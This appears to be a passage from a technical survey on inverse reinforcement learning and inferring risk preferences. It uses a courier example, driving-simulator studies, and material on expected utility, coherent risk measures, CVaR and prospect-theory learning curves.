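These results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for a finite record of behaviour. The method estimates the policy by maximum likelihood. From the rewards that fit this estimate, it then selects the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the expert visits.

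The error depends on how many variables describe the state and how smoothly the action values change with them. With N observations, d variables and smoothness b (roughly the number of derivatives), the squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2b/(2b + d)), apart from logarithmic factors. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate. If b = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data with two variables and about 3,200 times as much with ten. If the state changes slowly, the records must be longer still, because successive observations repeat much of the same information.

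The guarantee applies to the reward the rule selects, which may differ from the agent's true reward. For the courier with γ = 0.5, the true costs of a service and a worn bicycle are both 1, but the rule selects 0.4 and −0.2, as if the courier slightly preferred worn bicycles. A longer record would bring the estimate closer to 0.4 and −0.2.

### Choosing where to watch

If one environment is not enough, an observer who can choose among several should pick those that resolve the most ambiguity. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the environments.

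The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows a softmax policy with a known β. For each environment, it calculates how much the expert's policy would change if each combination of weights changed slightly. If the policy would not change at all, as when the change in weights amounts to reward shaping, that combination cannot be estimated in that environment. The algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then collects each new demonstration in the environment where the policy is most sensitive to the combinations that are still least certain.

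The measure of success is the largest loss, across the available environments, from using the learned reward to compute a policy. Villin and colleagues prove that after the initial phase this loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the initial phase. An environment outside the set may add a further loss from weights that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that loss.

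The experiments tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, using ten training environments. They measured the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. The first column of results is for training environments where rewards transfer about equally poorly between all pairs, and the second is for those where some pairs are much more alike than others.

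| Method | Loss × 100, evenly different | Loss × 100, unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method of choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

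Using several environments helped most when they differed from one another by similar amounts, but choosing among them then added little. Choice mattered more when some environments were nearly redundant. When all ten revealed the same information, every method, including copying, did about equally well.

In a second test, the algorithm chose among 100 mazes with three possible goals. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same loss that cycling reached with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it values all the squares it can reach equally.

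The version that did best in both tests skips the initial phase that the proof requires, so the theory does not yet explain its success. Villin and colleagues also used small simulated problems in which the expert followed the assumed model exactly. They extend the guarantees to cases where the expert departs from the model or the analyst has the wrong β, but the bound on the loss then includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the model's optimum.

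## What risk aversion means for choices made in sequence

The results in the last section all assume a courier who cares only about average cost. The first route always takes 40 minutes. The second takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 70 otherwise, for an average of 38, so this courier prefers it. A risk-averse courier may still choose the first. Economists usually model this choice with a curved utility function, while researchers in finance and operations research more often put extra weight on bad outcomes.

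### Expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the foundation for the economists' approach in the 1940s. Suppose a person can rank any two gambles, ranks them without cycles, and does not switch preferences abruptly when a probability changes slightly. Suppose also that mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses their preference. Then there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) explains that u is unique up to an affine transformation, so adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number changes no choice.

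What matters is therefore the shape of the curve. If u is concave, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, and the person is risk averse. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble X is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good:

CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured risk aversion by −u″(x)/u′(x), the curvature of u divided by its slope. Most applied work uses one of two families of curves, for which Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, give the formulas:

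| Family | u(x) | Arrow–Pratt measure |
|---|---|---|
| CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) | −exp(−κx)/κ | κ |
| CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) | x^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω), or log x if ω = 1 | ω/x |

In both families a parameter of zero means risk neutrality. As the parameter grows without limit, the certainty equivalent approaches the worst possible outcome.

For a CARA courier whose return is minus the travel time, the certainty equivalent is a time:

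(1/κ) log E[exp(κ × time)]

When κ is small, the certainty equivalent is close to the average plus κ/2 times the variance. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) uses this approximation to explain the formula. The second route has a variance of 256, so its certainty equivalent is roughly 38 + 128κ. The exact value reaches 40 minutes when κ is about 0.014 per minute, and a courier with a higher κ takes the first route.

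CRRA utility needs positive amounts, so we apply it to the minutes left before the courier's closing time. Suppose ω = 1. With 90 minutes left, the first route leaves 50 minutes. The second leaves 60 or 20, which the courier values the same as a certain 48.2, so the courier takes the first route. With 170 minutes left, the first route leaves 130 minutes. The second leaves 140 or 100, which the courier values the same as a certain 130.9, so the courier takes the second route. A CARA courier would choose the same route in both cases.

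### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost into one number. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, called a measure coherent if it has four properties. For any uncertain costs Z and Z′:

- *Monotonicity*: if Z never exceeds Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- *Translation invariance*: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a for any sure amount a.
- *Positive homogeneity*: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for any λ ≥ 0.
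- *Subadditivity*: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

Subadditivity is the idea that spreading risks should not make them worse. Percentiles, which many people use to measure risk, can violate it. The second route takes at most 30 minutes on 80% of trips, so its 80th percentile is 30 minutes. Two independent trips both stay within 30 minutes only 64% of the time, and the 80th percentile of their total is 100 minutes, far more than the 60 minutes obtained by adding their separate percentiles.

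Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is coherent. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average. At α = 0.8, the worst 80% of the courier's trips consist of the 20% with a delay and another 60% without one, and their average is (0.2 × 70 + 0.6 × 30)/0.8 = 40 minutes. A courier with a lower α takes the first route. A formula that also works when a gamble has only a few outcomes is

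CVaR(Z) = min over η of [ η + (1/α) E[max(Z − η, 0)] ]

For the second route this equals 30 + 8/α if α is at least 0.2, and 70 otherwise.

| Courier | Sure time as bad as the second route | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 38.0 | Second route |
| CARA, κ = 0.01 | 39.4 | Second route |
| CARA, κ = 0.02 | 41.0 | First route |
| CARA, κ = 0.1 | 54.6 | First route |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 38.9 | Second route |
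| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 46.0 | First route |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 70.0 | First route |

Artzner and colleagues also proved a representation theorem, which Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, use as the basis for inferring risk preferences ("Inferring a risk measure from choices"). When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure has the form

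ρ(Z) = max over q in a set B of Σ qᵢZᵢ

where B is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The agent in effect considers several distorted versions of the true probabilities and judges each option by the version that makes it look worst. For CVaR, B contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.8, the probability of a delay can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.25, and 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 is again 40 minutes. A courier who simply misjudged the odds was also indifferent at a believed probability of 0.25, so this choice cannot separate caution from a false belief.

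### Larger stakes

If every travel time doubles, every coherent risk measure doubles too, because such measures are positively homogeneous. A courier who uses one therefore ranks the routes as before. A CARA courier's ranking may change, because doubling the times has the same effect on choices as doubling κ. With the original times and κ = 0.01, the CARA courier takes the second route. After the doubling, that route is as bad as a sure 81.9 minutes, so the courier switches to the first, which now takes 80. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that a CARA agent becomes almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small enough.

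This sensitivity to scale lies behind a well-known objection to expected utility. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that a little risk aversion over small gambles implies an absurd amount over large ones. Suppose that, at any level of wealth w, a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Then

u(w + 110) − u(w) < u(w) − u(w − 100)

Because u is concave, the left side is at least 110u′(w + 110) and the right side is at most 100u′(w − 100). So u′, the value of one more dollar, falls by at least a factor of 10/11 for every $210 of extra wealth. Adding up the shrinking values, even an unlimited gain is worth no more than

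210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

dollars at their present value to the person. Losing $2,310 hurts at least that much. The person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $2,310 or winning any sum at all.

The CARA courier has the same problem. If κ is set so that the two original routes are equally good, multiplying all the times by ten would make the second route as bad as a sure trip of about 590 minutes, although it averages 380 minutes.

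James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that the problem arises for utility of wealth but not for utility of income, according to the summary in Schechter (2006), a paper also called *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. The proof assumes that the person refuses the small gamble at every level of wealth. Someone who values the gains and losses from each decision separately might do that without having a utility curve that flattens so fast. This reply keeps expected utility but gives up the idea that one curve over total wealth governs all of a person's choices.

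Abandoning expected utility does not necessarily avoid the problem either. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to a broad range of rival theories. A coherent measure avoids the problem for a single gamble, but it makes small risks matter as much, in proportion to their size, as large ones. A courier who accepts two extra minutes on average to avoid a possible 70-minute trip must also accept two extra seconds to avoid a possible 70-second one.

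### Unknown odds and reference points

Another objection comes from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose the urn with known contents when offered $10 for drawing a red ball, and choose it again when offered $10 for drawing a black one. No single belief about the other urn can justify both choices, since the first implies that fewer than half of its balls are red and the second that fewer than half are black. Changing the utility function cannot explain the choices either, because the prizes are the same throughout.

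Singh and colleagues point out that worst-case averages can account for this. Suppose a person thinks the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Whichever colour pays, the worst-case average is $4, compared with $5 for the known urn. However, CVaR with a 50–50 estimate for both urns would rate them equally, so the explanation works only if the analyst allows a wider set of probabilities for the unknown urn. A defender of expected utility can reply that the theory describes how people should choose, and that many might change their answers once they saw the conflict, but this does little to help an observer explain what people did.

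In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. They also tend to avoid risk when choosing among gains and seek it when choosing among losses. Suppose the courier expects a 40-minute trip and counts each minute lost twice. Leaving the other effects aside, the second route is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 × 30 = −4 and the first is worth 0, so the courier refuses the second. A courier who expects 70 minutes sees only gains, worth 32 on average by the second route and 30 by the first, and takes the second. Rabin thought that aversion to losses explained much of people's caution over small gambles.

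### When the past affects the next choice

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the rewards an agent has already collected do not affect what it should do next. This changes when the agent has a curved utility over its total return. Take the courier with ω = 1 again, and suppose an earlier delivery leaves 170 or 90 minutes before closing time, with equal probability. The best plan is to take the second route if 170 minutes are left and the first if 90 are. This plan is as good as a guaranteed 80.9 minutes to spare at the end of the day, compared with 80.6 for always taking the first route and 79.4 for always taking the second.

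An observer who records only the courier's location sees different choices in what looks like the same state, and may attribute the difference to noise. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, expect people's choices to depend on how much money they have so far. In their example, someone chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli think most people would take the gamble if they already had €1,000, but the €50 if they had earned nothing so far. This rests on intuition rather than an experiment, but it fits the common assumption that people become less averse to a given risk as they get richer.

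The remedy is to add the reward collected so far, y, to the state. The agent receives nothing until the end and then receives u(y). Without discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, y) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, y + r(s, a))

In this *enlarged state*, the best policy again depends only on the present. For the courier, adding a clock is enough. With discounting, the state must also include the discount accumulated so far. Lazzati and Metelli warn that the enlarged state space can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because different histories can produce different totals.

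CVaR of the total cost needs the same remedy. For a fixed η, the agent minimises the average excess of total cost over η, which depends on how much cost it has already run up. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria*, used this remedy to reduce the problem to an ordinary decision process. But the best η depends on α and on where the agent started, so the best policy also depends on both, as *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes for a closely related problem. Two couriers with identical preferences who reach the same junction after the same travel time may therefore choose differently because they set out from different places.

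CARA utility is an exception because the time already spent doesn't change how the options rank. Since exp(κ(y + t)) equals exp(κy) × exp(κt), that time multiplies the disutility of every option by the same factor. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved that without discounting, the average and exponential utility are essentially the only continuous criteria that an agent can optimise exactly without keeping track of past rewards. This makes CARA convenient, but it isn't evidence that people have CARA preferences.

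Discounting removes even this exception. Suppose a courier with κ = 0.02 plans one trip today and one tomorrow, and counts tomorrow's minutes half as much. Halving the stakes halves the effective κ, so the courier takes the first route today and plans to take the second tomorrow. If the courier recalculates the next morning, that trip's minutes count in full, and the courier abandons the plan and takes the first route again, although nothing unexpected has happened.

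### Measuring risk one step at a time

A preference is *time-consistent* if the agent never has reason to abandon its original plan later on. One way to guarantee this is to apply the risk measure at every step instead of once to the total. Ruszczyński (2009), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, developed this approach, which replaces the average in Bellman's equation with a risk measure. For costs c(s, a), it gives

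V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γρ(V(s′)) ]

The best action then depends only on the current state, but the resulting number is harder to interpret. Suppose a courier with α = 0.2 makes two independent trips by the second route. The worst fifth of the *totals* averages 108 minutes. Applying CVaR to each trip in turn gives 70 + 70 = 140 minutes, a total that occurs only when both trips run late, with probability 4%. If a tram always takes 60 minutes, two tram trips take 120 minutes, so a courier who looks at the total would rather take the second route twice, while one who measures risk step by step would take the tram.

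Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's remark that the two approaches are equivalent without discounting holds for exponential utility but, as the example shows, not for CVaR. An α estimated under one approach therefore cannot simply be used in the other. More generally, Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, found that time consistency conflicts with several desirable properties of risk measures.

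Lazzati and Metelli expect people's choices to depend on what they have already earned. Step-by-step measures rule this out unless past earnings are part of the state. If a courier's choices at the same junction depend on how much they earned that morning, that counts against a step-by-step model and in favour of a curved utility over total earnings ("Inferring a utility function from sequential choices").

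Neither approach by itself makes the agent's choices random, but risk measures weaken one argument for treating random choices as mistakes. An agent that maximises its average return never needs to randomise. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) showed that with step-by-step risk measures, a randomised policy may be strictly better than every deterministic one.

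## Inferring a risk measure from choices

Every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average over some set of probability distributions, so an analyst can infer how someone judges risk by finding that set. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach, and Singh and colleagues extended it. Both papers assume that the agent knows the possible outcomes and their costs, but not their probabilities. The agent takes the action with the lowest worst-case average cost over its set of distributions. The analyst starts by allowing every distribution and uses each observed action to rule some out. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume CVaR or any other formula in advance.

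### What one choice rules out

Suppose the courier now promises each customer an arrival time. The trip to the first customer takes 30 minutes on a clear road, 40 in slow traffic and 70 if the road is blocked. The cost is the square of the difference, in minutes, between the promised and actual arrival times. A courier who was sure of the odds would promise the average trip time. This courier promises 40 minutes.

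The analyst first looks for distributions that would make 40 the best promise, which are those with an average trip time of 40 minutes. The one with the highest average cost is 75% clear and 25% blocked, at 0.75 × 10² + 0.25 × 30² = 300. Every distribution in the courier's set must then satisfy

100 × P(clear) + 0 × P(slow) + 900 × P(blocked) ≤ 300

The expected cost would be 500 if the road were equally likely to be clear or blocked, so that distribution is not in the set. A courier who took that distribution seriously would have promised a later time.

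In general, let gⱼ(u) be the cost of action u under outcome j, and g′ⱼ(u) its slope. After observing the action u*, the analyst solves

τ′ = max over v of Σ vⱼ gⱼ(u*), subject to Σ vⱼ g′ⱼ(u*) = 0

where v can be any distribution over the outcomes. (The condition is looser if u* is at a limit, such as a pedal pressed to the floor.) Everything is linear in v, so this is a linear program. Every distribution in the agent's set has an average cost of at most τ′ at u*.

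This holds because some weighted mixture of the set's worst distributions for u* must have zero slope at u*. Otherwise, a small change of action would lower all their tied costs at once, and u* would not be optimal. The mixture's cost equals the agent's worst-case cost. The mixture is also a candidate in the linear program, so τ′ is at least as high as the worst-case cost, which no distribution in the set exceeds.

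For a second customer, the trip takes 20 minutes on a clear road, 60 in slow traffic and 30 if the road is blocked, because there is a short detour. The courier promises 30 minutes. The same calculation gives 100 × P(clear) + 900 × P(slow) ≤ 300. In the drawing below, each symbol is one distribution, in steps of 10 percentage points. The first promise rules out the distributions marked with dots, the second rules out those marked with circles, and those marked # remain.

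```
                  clear road certain
                          #
                         # #
                        # # #
                       o # # .
                      o o # . .
                     o o o . . .
                    o o o . . . .
                   o o o o . . . .
                  o o o o . . . . .
                 o o o o . . . . . .
                o o o o . . . . . . .
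   slow traffic certain      blocked road certain
```

Of the 66 distributions shown, 34 survive the first promise and 9 survive both.

### When the predictions converge

Singh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited observations, an analyst who uses the remaining set will predict the agent's actions exactly. The proof covers single decisions and needs several assumptions:

- The agent always acts optimally, and the analyst knows the costs.
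- Under each outcome, the cost is strictly convex in the action, so it has a single lowest point, and it rises without limit for extreme actions.
- The cost changes continuously with the state.
- The observed states come arbitrarily close to every state for which the analyst wants a prediction.

If the costs are not convex, the method still never removes a distribution that belongs in the set, but it may not remove enough of the others.

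The theorem guarantees correct predictions, but the inferred set may still differ from the courier's. For example, if every distribution in the courier's set gives a clear road at least a 50% chance, no promise the courier makes will rule out the top point of the drawing, where a clear road is certain. With these squared costs, that distribution is never worse than the courier's worst case, so including it does not change the courier's choices.

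Singh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with ten state variables, five controls and three outcomes. The prediction error fell sharply within about 10 demonstrations, and the remaining set was close to the true one after about 20.

Those simulated agents made no mistakes. If the courier carelessly promised the first customer 35 minutes, the calculation would rule out every distribution with more than a 12.5% chance of a blocked road, and no later promise could restore them. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their method. They note that if a driver is cautious at first and becomes risk-neutral halfway through, the method will still classify the driver as risk averse.

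### Unknown costs and longer plans

A driver who keeps a long gap may think the car ahead is likely to brake, or may mind a collision very much. When both the probabilities and the cost weights are unknown, the average cost contains products of the two. Majumdar and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, which keeps the program linear. Singh and colleagues then recover the cost weights by summing the products over outcomes, and the probabilities by summing them over features. The result is exact only if the products factor into probabilities and cost weights, which the linear program does not enforce. In a simulation with three cost features and 200 observations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

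Longer plans are harder to analyse because the analyst sees only how the driver reacted to the manoeuvre the leading car made. If the leading car accelerates, the record does not show how the driver would have responded to braking. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the driver looks only one manoeuvre ahead. They estimate the costs from the observed reactions, then use those costs to compute the missing reactions. When the driver looks further ahead, each missing reaction depends on later, unobserved plans, and the problem is no longer a linear program.

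Singh and colleagues therefore replace strict optimality with a softmax likelihood. The driver chooses among a fixed list of control sequences a, each with a risk-adjusted cost

τ(a) = ρ(cost of a in this period + soft minimum of τ over the next sequences)

The risk measure ρ applies at each manoeuvre in turn, as in the step-by-step approach. The sides of its set of distributions have fixed orientations but adjustable positions. In the driving study, these sides were lower and upper limits on the probability of each manoeuvre. A search adjusts the limits and the cost weights together to raise the likelihood of the recorded behaviour.

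This version tolerates mistakes, but the fitted set may now leave out distributions that belong in it, and the convergence proof no longer applies. The search can also stop at a solution that is not the best one.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tried this on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They asked participants to follow an "erratic driver" as closely as possible while staying behind it and avoiding a collision. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car held its speed, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not these probabilities. After a minute of practice in the simulator, each drove for about a minute to provide training data and another minute for test data.

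The comparison model was maximum-entropy IRL with a risk-neutral driver who knows the true probabilities. The table gives the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced the average prediction error on the test drive. Negative numbers mean it did worse.

| Participant | Distance to leader | Relative speed | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
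| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| Average | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

The risk-sensitive model improved most on the risk-neutral model's predictions of distance for participants 2, 9, 6 and 5, whom Singh and colleagues describe as more averse to risk or to unknown odds. Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average. The risk-sensitive model did best when the cars were close. At one such moment the driver braked, which the risk-sensitive model had given a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model favoured paths that closed the gap further. The risk-sensitive model did worst when the cars were five or six lengths apart and little was at stake. The two models did about equally well for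 participant 4, who stayed about three car lengths behind.

Singh and colleagues attribute the drivers' caution mainly to the leader's acceleration and braking, and call the two models comparable for sideways movement, where the errors were only 0.19 to 0.42 metres. In percentage terms, though, the average gain was as large for sideways movement as for distance, so some of the improvement may come from the model's extra flexibility and have little to do with caution about a collision.

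The earlier study by Majumdar and colleagues used a joystick, a simpler simulation, ten participants and the linear-programming method. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better for eight of the ten, with errors up to about 30% lower. But for participant 9 its error was 11.6, compared with 5.6 for the risk-neutral model, because the remaining set still covered almost every possible distribution. This offset most of the gains, so the average errors over all ten people were 5.9 for the risk-sensitive model and 6.0 for the risk-neutral model.

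### Choosing the next manoeuvre

Majumdar and colleagues suggested that participant 9 might need more training data, but more data helps only if it rules out something new. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that many demonstrations rule out only what earlier ones already had. They therefore let the leading car choose manoeuvres to expose parts of the set's boundary that earlier demonstrations missed.

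The direction of a cut depends on the costs of the observed action under each outcome, so the algorithm can estimate it in advance. For each possible manoeuvre, it samples actions the driver might take next and computes the direction of the cut each would produce. It then favours manoeuvres whose cuts would differ most from those that have already shrunk the set.

Chen and colleagues compared this with random manoeuvres on six simulated systems, running each method 30 times per system. Active choice reduced the prediction error faster and with less variation between runs. The evidence from people is much weaker. People tend to change their driving style from one run to the next, so Chen and colleagues did not compare the two methods on human drivers. They recorded one continuous drive with random manoeuvres and checked whether the algorithm would have favoured the most informative one, which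 was an acceleration. It would have given the acceleration a probability of 42%, only slightly more than the 38% for holding speed.

The method also assumes that the driver's set stays fixed, but Chen and colleagues note that people may revise their assessments as they watch the leader. Active choice could make this problem worse because it changes how often the driver sees each manoeuvre.

### Whether the set measures risk aversion

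Suppose 80% of the courier's trips have a clear road, 10% slow traffic and 10% a blocked road. A risk-neutral courier who knew this would have promised the first two customers 35 and 25 minutes. The courier actually promised 40 and 30, as at least three kinds of courier would. The promise to a third customer, whose trip takes 30 minutes on a clear road and 70 otherwise, distinguishes one of these kinds from the other two.

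| Courier | First customer | Second customer | Third customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds and is risk-neutral | 35 | 25 | 38 |
| Is risk-neutral but believes the odds are 60%, 20% and 20% | 40 | 30 | 46 |
| Knows the odds and minimises CVaR with α = 0.4 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Does not know the odds, thinks each kind of delay could have any probability up to 25%, and plans for the worst | 40 | 30 | 50 |

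The last two couriers have the same set, so they make the same promise to every customer, and we can't distinguish them by their promises, however many we record. Their promises would differ if the dispatcher published the true odds and both couriers believed them. The fourth courier and the one with the false belief would switch to 35, 25 and 38 minutes, while the courier who minimises CVaR would change nothing.

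The driving studies do not rule out any of these explanations. Singh and colleagues accept that their experiment involved unknown odds as well as risk, and they intend the set to capture both. But their risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, which the participants did not know. A fairer test of risk aversion would add a risk-neutral driver, like the second courier, whose beliefs are also fitted to the data. Without that comparison, the 22% gain for participant 2 could come entirely from better estimates of what that participant expected.

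The set fitted to participant 2 suggests that beliefs did matter. It gives braking a probability of roughly 0.5 to 0.85, but the true probability was 0.3. Many risk measures, including CVaR, depend only on how likely each cost is, and *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (2016) shows how to build this requirement into the estimate. Any such measure must treat equally likely manoeuvres alike. Holding speed, accelerating and braking were equally likely, so a set that always gave braking at least 0.5 would have to give the other two at least 0.5 as well, and the total would exceed 1. Therefore no such measure, applied to the true probabilities, can produce participant 2's set. Either the driver overestimated the chance of braking or the fit was wrong, and Singh and colleagues do report slight overfitting.

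False beliefs were even more likely in the joystick study, where the leader slowed down on only 2.5% of its manoeuvres. The one-minute practice run with random manoeuvres contained 30 of them, so participants saw the leader slow down less than once on average before the recorded drive. Majumdar and colleagues add that a cautious participant may have overestimated how much the leader would slow down, another mistake that looks like caution. Chen and colleagues call one participant "risk-seeking" because that driver seemed to think braking unlikely, but this expectation alone doesn't show how much risk the driver was willing to take.

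Unknown odds can also change behaviour without any false belief. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) cites an experiment in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley were willing to pay about $41 on average for bets on the temperature in San Francisco, but $25 for similar bets on Istanbul. The bets came in complementary pairs, so, as with Ellsberg's urns, no belief about the odds can explain why people would pay less for both Istanbul bets.

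Ghirardato and colleagues also infer a set of distributions from choices, but they warn that the set can reflect traits unrelated to unknown odds, because people depart from expected utility even when they know the probabilities. To filter those traits out, the analyst needs some events whose odds can be assumed clear to the person. The same person may well depart from expected utility both when the odds are unknown and when they are known. Dean and Ortoleva's *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* describes an agent who plans for the worst of several possible beliefs when the odds are unknown, and for the worst of several distortions of the probabilities when they are known.

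In a simulation from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), two agents minimise CVaR, but one uses a single best estimate of the unknown odds and the other considers a range of probabilities. A short route is better on average than a safe detour, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. While the agents have few observations of the hazard, the first takes unsafe routes and the second stays safe. An observer who attributed this difference to their attitudes to risk would be wrong, because both use the same risk measure.

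The analyst can avoid the problem by assuming one of the unknowns. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) learns a distribution of rewards from demonstrations but fixes the risk measure in advance, usually as CVaR with α = 0.05. If the demonstrator is less cautious than this measure implies, the learned distribution may be wrong in a way that compensates for the mismatch. The analyst can instead tell people the odds. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) infers a risk measure from noisy answers to questions that state every probability (see "Telling costs, risk aversion and mistakes apart"). If people understand and believe those probabilities, ignorance of the odds cannot explain their answers.

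## Inferring a utility function from sequential choices

The driving studies describe a person's attitude to risk with a set of probability distributions. A utility curve is more compact and can also represent loss aversion or the effect of past earnings. To infer such a curve from sequential choices, an analyst must first decide what the agent applies it to. In one model, the agent applies the curve at every step, to the difference between what happened and what the agent expected. In another, the agent applies it once, to the total return.

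### A curve for surprises

In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of each action's value and corrects it after every step. The size of the correction depends on the surprise:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is the reward the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. An ordinary agent corrects its estimate in proportion to δ. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, pass the surprise through a curve taken from prospect theory first:

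Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + step size × v(δ)

where v(δ) is k₊δ^ζ₊ for a good surprise and −k₋|δ|^ζ₋ for a bad one. If k₋ is larger than k₊, the agent reacts more strongly to bad surprises and ends up with a lower estimate of risky actions. Exponents below 1 mean that a surprise twice as large has less than twice the effect.

The estimates settle where the values of v(δ) average zero. Suppose the courier's second route, which takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 70 otherwise, comes to seem as bad as a sure m minutes. With the same exponent ζ for both kinds of surprise, m solves

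0.8 × k₊(m − 30)^ζ = 0.2 × k₋(70 − m)^ζ

| k₋/k₊ | ζ | Sure time as bad as the second route | Sure time as bad as an even chance of 30 or 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 38.0 | 62.0 |

The courier in the last row is averse to losses but values the second route exactly as a risk-neutral courier does, because the low exponent shrinks the effect of the rare 70-minute trip. We can't tell these couriers apart from any number of choices between the two original routes, but we can by using a gamble with different odds. Whatever the gamble, we can infer only the ratio of k₊ to k₋ from the behaviour of an agent that has finished learning, because doubling both doubles every v(δ) and leaves the average at zero.

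### Recovering the curve from simulated agents

To infer the parameters, Ratliff and Mazumdar assume that the agent has finished learning and chooses by softmax from its final Q values. They then adjust the curve by gradient descent to make the recorded choices more likely. This requires the derivative of each Q value with respect to each parameter. They prove that these derivatives solve an equation much like Bellman's, which can also be solved by repeated substitution. With exponents below 1, the prospect-theory curve is infinitely steep at zero, which makes the computation slow and unreliable, so they use a slightly shifted version whose slope stays finite.

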